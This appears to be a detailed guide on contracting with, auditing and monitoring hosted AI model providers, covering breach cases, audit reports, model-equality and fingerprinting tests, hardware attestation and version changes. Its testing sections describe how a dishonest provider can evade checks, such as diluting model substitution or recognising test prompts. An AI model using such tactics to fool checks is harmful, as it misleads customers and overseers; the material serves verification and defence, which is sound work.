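Article 30(2) lists terms that a financial firm must include in every technology contract. They include a full description of the service, the countries where the provider stores and processes data, help with incidents at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance, and the return of data if the provider becomes insolvent or stops trading. For critical functions, Article 30(3) adds precise service levels, audit rights and a transition period. The list is also useful to other organisations, but it was written for technology services in general and leaves open some questions that an AI service raises.

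| Subject | Common wording | What it leaves open | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "We do not train on your data" | Use for testing models, for abuse filters or for "improving the service"; answers that a user has rated | No use of inputs, outputs or anything derived from them except to serve this customer |
| Retention | "Zero data retention available" | Which products, who switches it on | The list of endpoints and data types described above |
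| Model changes | "We may update the service" | Silent changes to the model behind a name | Fixed version names, notice of changes, time to test, a right to leave |
| Fine-tuned weights | "You own your fine-tuned model" | Whether the customer can download it, who else may use it | Exclusive use, a download where the licence allows it, deletion of checkpoints |
| Quality of answers | Usually nothing | Deliberately altered answers to suspected copiers | A promise to block openly instead |
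| Subcontractors | "A current list is on our website" | Firms that host development machines | Every firm that can reach the data, with notice of changes |

If the base model is proprietary, owning the fine-tuned weights doesn't let the customer run them anywhere else. The useful rights in that case are exclusive use of the weights and a copy of the training settings and cleaned dataset, so that the customer can repeat the work on another model. If the base model is open-weight, the customer can usually take the adapter elsewhere. The contract should fix the adapter's file format and require the exact version of the base model, because an adapter only works properly with the model it was trained on.

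Changes to the service matter more in an AI contract than in most cloud contracts, because a new model version can meet every availability target and still give worse answers to the customer's questions. Ordinary service levels measure whether the system replied and how fast. A customer that depends on answer quality can add a target based on its own test set, for example, that the share of correct answers won't fall by more than two percentage points. Few providers will guarantee this, but many will accept a weaker term that lets the customer leave without penalty if the share falls further than that.

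A small company can't negotiate these terms. It has to accept the provider's standard contract or go elsewhere, but it can compare several providers' standard contracts against the table and choose to send less data. A large bank has more leverage, and a provider that wants its business has to accept DORA's mandatory terms.

Under OPS.3.2, the provider passes its customers' terms on to its own subcontractors. Contracts tend to fail at this step. For example, a provider can't keep a promise to delete data within a day if its cloud company keeps backups for 90 days. The provider should check its suppliers' terms before it writes its own.

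### Limiting what the provider can reach

A contract can't stop an intruder, so the customer should also assume that someone will eventually steal every credential the provider holds.

Uber had done part of this well by keeping the storage separate from its other systems, and the stolen credentials gave access to nothing else. Cursor had made its key read-only, which stopped the intruder from changing the traces but not from reading them, and they contained enough for the intruder to get further. Before giving a provider read access, the customer should search the data for credentials as thoroughly as it would before publishing it.

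Giving the provider no standing access is safer still. The customer's own program can send each file with the request or, if the files are too large, create a link to a single file that expires after an hour. An intruder at the provider would then find a few working links and no key to the whole store. Some training jobs need access for days, which the customer can grant for the length of the job and withdraw automatically when it ends.

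Restricting a key to the provider's network addresses is also worth doing, though an intruder inside Fireworks' systems could have worked from those addresses.

Alerts have to be based on behaviour, because the login will be valid. If a provider that normally reads 400 new files a day suddenly reads 100,000 old ones, someone should get a call. The customer can also plant a few decoys in the shared data, such as a fake credential that grants no access but raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Cursor's intruder was looking for credentials in the traces and would probably have tried a decoy.

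### Supervising the provider and reacting to an incident

Article 28(3) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and OPS.2.3 has a similar requirement for outsourced processes. For an AI service, the register should also list the keys and storage the provider can use, and the model versions and fine-tuned weights it holds, so that the organisation can cut the provider off quickly.

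Notion's case shows why speed matters. Notion disconnected overnight after a first warning that concerned only synthetic data, when a cautious manager might have waited for details. Three days later, it learned that customer data might be involved.

Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks the day after disconnecting, and that decision is harder to judge. Deletion protects against further theft, but it can also destroy the customer's best record of what the provider was storing. Notion then depended on Fireworks to tell it what the intruders had taken. A customer in this position should list the files, with their sizes and dates, before deleting them.

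Deadlines for breach notices need a clear starting point. Under the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to report it to the authority, while its provider only has to tell the organisation "without undue delay". If Notion's transcripts left Fireworks on 24 October, 13 days passed before Notion heard that customer data might be among them. The contract should require a first notice within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion, even if the provider can't yet say whose data is affected, and updates at fixed intervals after that. Early notices will sometimes be false alarms, and the customer should promise not to hold those against the provider, or the provider will stop sending early notices.

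### Dependence on one provider

Article 29 requires a financial firm to consider whether it could easily replace a provider and whether several of its contracts depend on the same provider. The second is hard to check for AI services because the shared provider is often a subcontractor. For example, a software company that used both Notion and Cursor in October had no contract with Fireworks, but both suppliers had given data to Fireworks. Fireworks in turn depended on its cloud company. To find such overlaps, the customer has to collect its suppliers' lists of subcontractors and look for names that appear more than once.

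Financial supervisors have begun to oversee the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA. The 19 providers included the big cloud companies, but no firm whose main business is developing AI models. Britain has a similar regime, and the Treasury decides which suppliers it covers. A bank that relies on a specialised AI host can't assume that a supervisor is examining that host.

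Zeabur, one of the hosting platforms that intruders breached in October, is closing because of the breach. Its customers now need copies of their own data more than they need their contracts, because a right to compensation from a closed company may be worth little. SS2/21 calls leaving a provider in these circumstances a stressed exit and tells firms to prepare for it separately from a planned exit.

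Providers can also withdraw access while staying in business. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that the coding company Windsurf had to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive complained that it got less than five days' notice. That September, Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are in countries where it doesn't offer its service, such as China. A customer can lose access to a model because of its current or expected owners, even if it has used the model properly and paid its bills.

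For some customers, these are good reasons to choose open-weight models, which many hosts offer. Cursor moved all its inference away from Fireworks within weeks of the breach. A customer who plans to switch hosts this way should check that the second host doesn't rent its machines from the same cloud company as the first.

### What a customer can take along

Prompts are text, so they are easy to copy, but they don't always work as well with another model because developers adjust them over months to how one model behaves. Long instructions that prevented one model's mistakes can cause new mistakes in another.

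A customer leaving a provider can easily move fine-tuned weights if the base model is open and the customer has a copy, but usually can't if the base model is proprietary. The customer can move the training examples in either case, provided it kept them. A searchable index of documents has to be rebuilt, because the numbers that one embedding model produces can't be used with another.

The most useful thing to keep is the evaluation set, which pairs questions from the customer's own work with expert-approved answers and lets the customer judge any replacement in hours. The customer should store it outside the provider's systems, both to have it available when judging a replacement and because a provider that has the questions could train on them.

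Customers shouldn't count on being able to download their data at the last moment. After the breach, Fireworks switched off self-service dataset downloads for sound security reasons, but any customer without a copy then had to ask for one. For high protection needs, OPS.2.3 suggests an escrow agreement, in which a third party keeps a copy of the software. For an AI service, that copy would have to include the model's weights, which the developer of a proprietary model is unlikely to agree to.

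Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has limited the notice period for leaving a cloud service to two months and the move itself normally to 30 days. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The Act covers the customer's data and the digital assets that the customer has the right to use independently of the contract, which probably don't include a fine-tuned version of a proprietary model. The Commission proposed amendments in late 2025, so a customer should check the current text before relying on these periods.

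### An exit estimate

Suppose a company's support service runs on the model fine-tuned on ten thousand conversations, and the company has to replace the provider. It compares two designs. In the first, the base model is open-weight and the company has a copy of its adapter. In the second, the model is proprietary and stays with the provider. The figures are illustrative and given in working days, and the tasks are done one after another.

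| Task | Open-weight model, own copy of the adapter | Proprietary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and examine a provider, sign | 15 | 15 |
| Load the adapter, or fine-tune again | 1 | 10 |
| Adjust the prompts | 2 | 10 |
| Run the evaluation set and fix problems | 3 | 5 |
| Change connections, keys and logs | 5 | 5 |
| Trial with part of the traffic | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 55 |

While the model is unavailable, the company needs extra support staff at €1,200 a day. The cost of an exit therefore depends on how much notice the company gets and whether it has already signed and connected a second provider, which saves 20 days.

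| Situation | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days' notice, nothing prepared | 11 days, €13,200 | 35 days, €42,000 |
| No notice, nothing prepared | 31 days, €37,200 | 55 days, €66,000 |
| 20 days' notice, second provider ready | No gap | 15 days, €18,000 |
| No notice, second provider ready | 11 days, €13,200 | 35 days, €42,000 |

If access ends without notice, the second provider saves €24,000 in either design. Assuming minimum fees and testing cost €6,000 a year, the second provider pays for itself on these figures alone only if the company expects to lose access suddenly more than once in four years, which is frequent. If a day without the model cost €10,000, the saving would be €200,000, and a 3% chance of sudden loss each year would be enough to justify the expense. A company should therefore estimate the cost of one lost day first, since the decision depends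 on it more than on the number of days.

The free preparation is worthwhile in any case. Without its own copy of the adapter, the company in the first column would have to fine-tune again, which would take nine more days and cost another €10,800. If it also lacked the conversations, it couldn't fine-tune again.

Article 28(8) requires financial firms to test such plans for critical functions. To check its estimate, the company can send its evaluation set to a second provider once a quarter and record the score and the hours the test took. If the score is far below the current model's, the estimate of ten days for adjusting prompts was too low.

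## Testing whether the provider's assurances hold

Customers usually can't visit the data centre to check whether a provider is keeping its contractual promises, but they can read an auditor's report and run their own tests through the API. Each method can check some promises that the other can't, and a few promises can't be checked by either.

### How an auditor examines a provider

C5 audits normally follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of subjects other than financial statements. SOC 2 is a similar American procedure with its own criteria, and only the security criteria are compulsory. For both, the provider first describes its service and controls in writing. The auditor interviews staff, inspects settings and records, and gives an opinion on whether the controls meet the criteria.

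BDO's *BSI C5* distinguishes Type 1 reports, which assess how controls are designed, from Type 2 reports, which assess how effective they are over a period. If a provider promises to delete fine-tuning uploads after 30 days, a Type 1 auditor checks on one date that a deletion program exists and is set to 30 days. A Type 2 auditor also picks some uploads from the past year and checks that they are gone. Only the Type 2 audit could reveal that the program had crashed every weekend in March. German health care has required Type 2 reports since July 2025, according to Rödl & Partner.

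Even a Type 2 audit relies on samples. If the deletion program misses 5% of uploads and the auditor checks 25, the chance that all 25 were deleted is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. A clean result is therefore good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

Auditors call a failed test an exception. They can list several exceptions and still give a favourable opinion if they think the provider meets the criteria overall. The customer should read the exceptions as well as the opinion, and ask whether each one affected systems that hold its data. Two missed deletions in a sample of 25 would be serious for a hospital, even if the auditor's opinion was favourable.

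### Scope, dates and excluded subcontractors

A report covers only the services it names. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) covers one of the German hosting company's products. HKKG's *Audit Report* (2025), a Type 2 opinion on the provider Kisters, covers only its infrastructure service (rented machines and storage), so it would not cover a model service running on those machines. The 2025 C5 report for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers 183 services, so a customer has to look up each AI service it uses and the region it uses it in.

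Audit reports also go out of date. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025), on the Polish provider CloudFerro, covers a period that ended in June 2024. AI providers add products quickly, and the audit would not cover a fine-tuning service launched after that period. Providers often cover the time since the audit period with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor hasn't checked that letter.

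The gaps in a provider's assurances that are easiest to miss involve its subcontractors. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* describes two ways a report can cover them. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the subcontractor's services and the controls it should have, but the auditor doesn't examine those controls. The provider's management chooses the method, according to a document published by the US Department of Labor (2022). If an AI provider rents all its accelerators from a cloud company and carves that company out of its report, the customer also needs the cloud company's own report.

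Both methods leave some controls to the customer. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* calls these complementary user entity controls. For an AI service, they might include protecting API keys and removing former employees' access. The auditor assumes the customer has these controls in place, so a customer without them can't rely on the auditor's conclusion.

The following checklist applies this to an AI service. The customer should look for each part in the provider's system description and ask about any that are missing.

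| Part of the service | What to look for | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator clusters | The clusters themselves, including rented ones | Weak separation of tenants |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Uploads, tokenised copies and checkpoints | Training data that outlives the job |
| Model registry | Who can replace a model, and how the provider checks new ones | Altered or malicious weights |
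| Development machines | Whether they hold or can reach customer data | A side entrance to that data |
| Logs and abuse filters | What they store, for how long, and who reads it | Prompts kept despite a promise |
| Subcontractors | Inclusive or carve-out, and the dates of their own reports | Controls that nobody tested |

Intruders reached Fireworks customers' data through the company's development machines, so a clean report on its production service alone would have been of little use to those customers.

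An auditor may give a model registry little attention even when it is in scope. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to inspect how a provider vets the containers, models and functions it publishes to customers, but an auditor working from a general catalogue of cloud controls may never ask about models.

### How many AI-specific assessments are public

Published C5 opinions are easy to find, but a search for AIC4 attestations found none. Unpublished ones may exist, because providers usually show such reports only to customers. BSI keeps no public list even for C5, and centron's *BSI C5 explained* advises readers to request the report from the provider.

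At least seven organisations have submitted assessments to the AI Controls Matrix's public registry. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk. The registry also has entries for Critical AI, OneShield's AI Hub and FluencyRank. Most of the seven sell applications, not hosted models.

A registry entry is also limited evidence. At Level 1, the organisation fills in the questionnaire itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that Level 2, which Microsoft and Zendesk have reached, adds an automated score for the answers and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate means that an outside body has examined how the organisation manages AI, but neither level requires an auditor to test each control in the matrix. Customers should also check which questionnaire an entry contains,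 because one provider of hosted inference and training listed in June 2026 has a self-assessment against the older Cloud Controls Matrix.

For now, most customers will have to combine a general cloud report with their own questions about models and training data. A completed AI questionnaire helps because the customer can ask for evidence to support specific answers and write the important ones into the contract.

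### Comparing the endpoint with a trusted copy

An auditor's report rarely shows which model answered a particular request. A provider can save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the promised one (storing its weights with less precision). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can test for such changes using only the text of the answers.

The customer sends each prompt many times to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. For an open-weight model, the trusted copy can be the published weights running on a rented machine. For a proprietary model, the customer has no independent copy, but can test a reseller against the developer's own API, or compare new answers with saved ones to see whether the endpoint has changed.

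Models choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies also give different answers. The test therefore compares the whole pattern of answers, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Each "similarity" is an average over pairs of answers. If both groups come from the same model, answers from different groups should be as similar as answers from the same group, so the result should be close to zero.

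For example, suppose a customer asks for the name of a colour ten times on each side. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 8 | 2 |
| Endpoint | 3 | 7 |

Two answers drawn at random (with replacement) from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two drawn the same way from the endpoint match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. An answer from the trusted copy matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

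To test whether chance could explain this, the customer mixes all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the MMD. Of all possible splits, 7% give an MMD of at least 0.50. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the customer can't conclude that the models differ. If 20 answers on each side had shown the same proportions, the figure would have been 0.4%, which is convincing evidence of a difference.

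Longer answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%.

### What the audits found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. Testing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. A failed test doesn't show that the provider swapped the model, because quantization or a wrongly implemented setting can also cause a failure. But some deviations were as large as those between different models. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the study states that no provider saw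 the results before publication.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models without regional restrictions. They found 17 that had been used in 187 research papers, and tested three closely with fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of many known models. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) fingerprinted endpoints on OpenRouter using one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", in an audit that cost $7.20 in total.

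| Audit | Endpoints | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, for Llama models | Answers differ from the published weights | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, at three shadow APIs | Fingerprint matches another model | 11 |
| Parikh | 96, on OpenRouter | Fingerprint matches another model | 4 |

In the worst case in Zhang and colleagues' audit, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and 37% through the shadow APIs. But four of the 11 endpoints that failed matched a larger or newer model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a substitution would hardly save the reseller money, so some of these matches may be errors. The fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints in a controlled trial.

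Only one of Parikh's four failures was clearly a different model. That endpoint was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its output identified it as Gemma 4 and it charged for Gemma 4's token counts. Another failure was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed, though most of those still matched the right model. Providers therefore seem to rarely substitute a different model on a platform that discloses its routes, but they commonly differ in how they run the same model.

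### Honest providers that fail and dishonest ones that pass

Providers often add their own instructions before the customer's prompt, which changes the answers but not the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the MMD test then wrongly flagged honest providers 67% of the time. Their alternative offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. This method reduced the false flags to 7% and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models tested.

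Customers can check the token counts on their bills for signs that the provider has added instructions to their prompts. Parikh sent a one-line question and was billed for 12 input tokens on GPT-4o but 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Models split text into tokens differently, but not differently enough to explain that gap. A normal count doesn't rule out added text, since several GPT-5 models could give the current date with no extra tokens on the bill.

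A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If a fraction *ε* of the answers comes from the substitute, the true MMD is *ε*² times its value under a full swap. In the colour example, substituting the model on 10% of requests would reduce the MMD from 0.50 to 0.005, far too small to detect in a few hundred answers.

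*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual odd answers instead. It scores how surprising each answer would be from the promised model, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the extreme cases. With 200 requests and 10% dilution, it caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An adapted MMD test never reached that rate in the set-ups where the company compared the two. But *API-TAIL* missed the dilution when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer with default settings. It also needs a local copy of the promised model, so it doesn't work for proprietary models.

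Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and use the promised model only for those. The customer should therefore test with prompts that resemble its own work, send them through its normal account, and spread them over several days.

Repeated testing needs a strict threshold. A customer that tests an honest provider's endpoint every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Even at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 41%. After a failed test, the customer should repeat it with fresh prompts, check the token counts, and ask the provider about settings and added instructions before making any accusation.

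### Hardware attestation and mathematical proofs

Hardware that supports confidential computing can give stronger evidence than answers can. With an open-weight model, the check works like this:

1. The inference server calculates a hash of the weights when it loads them.
2. The customer sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the number, the hash and a measurement of the server software.
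4. The customer checks the signature, compares the software with its published source code, and compares the hash with that of the promised weights.
5. The customer encrypts its requests so that only this server can read them, which stops the provider from sending some of them elsewhere.

The customer needs the hash of the exact version in use, because quantizing a model changes its hash. For a proprietary model, the hash shows only whether the weights are the same as before. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an auditing program inside protected hardware. The program tests the secret weights, for example for resistance to prompt injection, and certifies the score for their hash. The customer can then check, without seeing the weights, that the server has loaded the ones that were tested.

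Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one NVIDIA H100 processor. The first token arrived 9% to 16% later, and with 64 simultaneous requests the server produced about 3% fewer tokens per second. The larger obstacle is that customers can't add attestation themselves, because the provider has to offer it. Attestation also shifts the customer's trust to the chip manufacturer, and physical attacks such as TEE.fail remain possible.

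Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware manufacturer. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model and later proves that an answer came from it, without revealing the weights. Producing one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The method isn't yet practical for checking everyday requests to a large model.

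### Which promises can anyone check?

| Promise | Who can check it | How | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promised model answers | Customer | Comparison tests or hardware attestation | Occasional swaps, without attestation |
| Latency and availability | Customer | Timed requests, including at busy hours | Little |
| Processing in one region | Customer, in part | Response times | Where copies of the data go |
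| Deletion of uploads and checkpoints | Auditor | Samples from storage and backups | Copies outside the audit's scope |
| Limited staff access | Auditor | Permissions, access logs and approvals | Rare misuse, gaps in the logs |
| No retention anywhere in the chain | Nobody, reliably | Separate evidence from each firm | Any copy that nobody looked for |

The customer can test the provider's claim about region by timing replies, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a test machine in Frankfurt receives the first word of a new answer 60 milliseconds after sending the request, the model can be at most 6,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. That rules out Virginia but not Dublin or Helsinki. Large models often take longer than that to produce the first word, and then the test excludes even less. A quick reply from the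 gateway alone doesn't show where the model is, because the model may run somewhere else. An auditor can also check where the provider's machines and backups are.

Customers cannot verify deletion themselves, because an API can report a file as deleted while a backup still contains it, but an auditor can check the backup. A customer with sensitive training data can ask for the next audit's sample to include the kinds of files it stores, including checkpoints.

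A promise that no firm in the chain retains data is much harder to check. A request may pass through an application, a gateway, a model host and a cloud company, and a separate service may collect error reports. Each firm's auditor examines that firm's description of its system and may exclude the next firm from the audit. If a customer were 95% sure of each of these five firms, and their failures were independent, it could be only about 77% sure of the whole chain. Notion did not learn that Fireworks had retained its data until after intruders had accessed it.

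If the server's source code is public and contains nothing that stores prompts, the customer can use hardware attestation to verify that the server is running that code. But the application in front of the server may still log the prompts. Decoy credentials in the prompts can reveal a leak if someone tries them, but the prompts may have leaked even if no one does. If data must not be retained anywhere, the customer should remove it before sending the request or run the model on its own machines.

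## Changing, monitoring and retiring a hosted model

An audit report or comparison test describes a service as it was on one day or over one period, but hosted models change often. The provider replaces the model, updates the software that runs it and eventually shuts it down, usually on a schedule the provider sets.

### Why a new model isn't a patch

A software patch leaves most of a program's behaviour unchanged, but when a provider replaces a model, any answer may differ, even though the customer's program usually sends the same requests and gets answers in the same form. Changes to the interface are easier to handle because they cause errors. For example, the latest version of Anthropic's API no longer has the setting that controls randomness and rejects requests that use it.

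In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They compared three upgrades on three benchmarks, and counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that these models find hard, so an easier workload would probably show fewer changes.

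Asking each question only once would have missed most of these regressions. In a single run, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions appeared as new failures, and the other 88 of that run's 175 new failures were not reliable regressions.

Some regressions affect only the format. On the instruction-following benchmark, the score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict checking, but by only 0.04 points when the checker tolerated small deviations. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar problems from a small manual trial of Claude models, in which one version wrapped its output in extra metadata. Such a change could break a program that reads the output, even if a person might not notice it.

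### What a fixed version name fixes

Customers can reduce unexpected model changes by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version by name. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a new version. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases, for example, move to each new stable version. Production systems should use pinned names and log the version the provider reports.

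A pinned model name usually fixes the weights but not the serving software, hardware or filters. An update to Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users' early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

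In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. They recorded the configuration identifier that OpenAI returned with each answer. Even the most stable name, a dated version, returned 37 different identifiers. This shows that the configuration changes often, but not that the answers get worse.

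In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the output instead. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to each endpoint, requested one token and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then compared each day's averages with the next day's. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

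The method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for running the MMD test every hour. It doesn't show what changed, and no provider confirmed a specific change. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. Providers have a good reason to hide log-probabilities, because they help attackers copy a model.

### How many test cases a regression set needs

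Before switching versions, the customer should run a regression set, which is a fixed collection of test cases. It can build this set from the evaluation set it keeps for judging new providers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including core tasks and past failures, and running the set after any change to the model, prompt templates or retrieval ranking, or after major changes to the documents. The set should also include prompt injections and requests the model should refuse, because a new version can give better answers overall but be less resistant to attacks.

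Suppose the support model fails on 2% of questions and the company wants to notice a rise to 4%. With 100 test questions, it would expect two failures before and four after. An unchanged model would produce four or more failures in about one run in seven, so 100 questions are too few. The usual formula for the number of questions per version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

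Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two failure rates. Setting *z₁* to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z₂* to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise:

n = 6.18 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 897

| Test design | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 897 per version |
| The same, with a 95% chance of noticing the rise | about 1,570 per version |
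| Same questions for both versions, if 3% newly fail and 1% newly pass | about 620 |
| Old failure rate already known from long use | about 390 |

Using the same questions for both versions takes less testing and shows which answers got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a change from a correct answer to a wrong one a negative flip. With 1,000 questions, the third design in the table would have 30 negative flips among 980 previously correct answers, a rate of 3.1%. Someone should read all 30, because one wrong answer about a refund deadline may matter more than ten awkward greetings.

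Asking 900 different questions tests more of the workload than asking 90 questions ten times each. Repetition is useful for the few questions where even an occasional failure would be serious.

OpenAI has scheduled its evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026, which gives customers another reason to store their tests outside a provider's systems.

### Gradual rollout and rollback

After the regression set passes, the customer can send a small share of real traffic to the new version. A 5% share of 2,000 daily requests gives 100 answers a day. If the old failure rate is well known, four days are enough to notice the same rise from 2% to 4%, provided that a person or an automated check detects each failure. The customer should assign whole accounts to one version, so that no conversation changes models halfway through.

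To roll back, the customer needs the old prompts and settings as well as access to the old model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers who don't use a model for 15 days may lose access to it if it is due for retirement. A fallback that receives no traffic could therefore be unavailable when the customer needs it, but a few test requests a week prevent this.

### Notice before a model shuts down

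Providers give very different amounts of notice. The rows for Microsoft and Google Cloud reflect their rules in May 2026.

| Provider | Notice | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised models; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments switch to a new model unless the customer opted out |
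| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version appears | Requests fail |

Providers can shorten these periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows faster retirements for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in the announcement. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model early because of security problems.

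The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own schedules. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o stop working at OpenAI in January 2027, when the base model does, while Microsoft planned to keep those on its platform running until October 2027.

Even 60 days can be too short for a customer that has never changed models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months and that a structured process of testing and rewriting prompts cut this to a couple of weeks.

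Microsoft's customers can also set a deployment to upgrade as soon as a new default version is available, or never to upgrade automatically. A deployment that never upgrades stops working when its model retires. An outage is inconvenient for a support chatbot but may be safer for a system that checks contracts, because people would notice it sooner than a change in answers from an untested version, which may go unnoticed for weeks. Microsoft advises customers to keep a list of every application with its model version, region, upgrade setting, fallback and owner.

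### What to log without keeping prompts

Monitoring should catch both bad updates and intruders. RAND's advice to monitor regularly leaves open what to record and how long to keep it. The provider can record the following without storing any prompts:

| Place | What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Request number, time, identifier of the key (not the key itself), source address, model requested, token counts, result | Stolen keys, campaigns to copy the model |
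| Inference server | Request number, hashes of the model and adapter, software version, settings, filter decisions, errors | Which configuration gave a particular answer |
| Node | Programs started, administrators' logins, access to weights and datasets, outbound connections, driver errors | Break-ins, theft of weights |

The request number links an answer to the key used to request it and the model that produced it. The provider shouldn't log the exact time of each token, because these timings can reveal a conversation's topic.

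Investigations can take more than a month, so logs kept for only 30 days may be deleted before anyone knows what to look for. Keeping metadata for a year is a reasonable starting point if the contract allows it. Prompts and answers need much shorter retention periods.

An investigator will sometimes need the text. There are three main designs:

| Design | What the investigator can't see |
|---|---|
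| The provider keeps metadata only | What anyone asked, what an answer disclosed, whether a prompt injection caused an action |
| The provider also keeps the text, encrypted under the customer's key | Any text if the customer refuses to help or loses the key; the same attack on several customers |
| The provider keeps metadata and the customer keeps the text | Requests that a thief sent straight to the provider with a stolen key |

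In the encrypted design, the server generates a new key for each record, encrypts the text with it, then encrypts that key with the customer's public key and discards the unencrypted key. After that, only someone with the customer's private key can read the record. Some services instead let the provider's systems use the customer's key on request, so an intruder with administrator rights on those systems may be able to use it too.

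A provider that promises never to write prompts to disk can't keep encrypted copies either. For a customer that wants zero data retention, the provider can therefore keep only metadata, though the customer can store its own copy of the text if it needs one. That copy won't include requests made with a stolen API key, because they never pass through the customer's systems.

The provider can narrow this gap by storing a keyed hash of each prompt, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. An investigator who has a malicious prompt can then check whether anyone else received it. The hash matches only exact copies, and whoever holds the key can test guesses at short prompts. A customer with strict secrecy requirements may reasonably refuse to have its prompts hashed.

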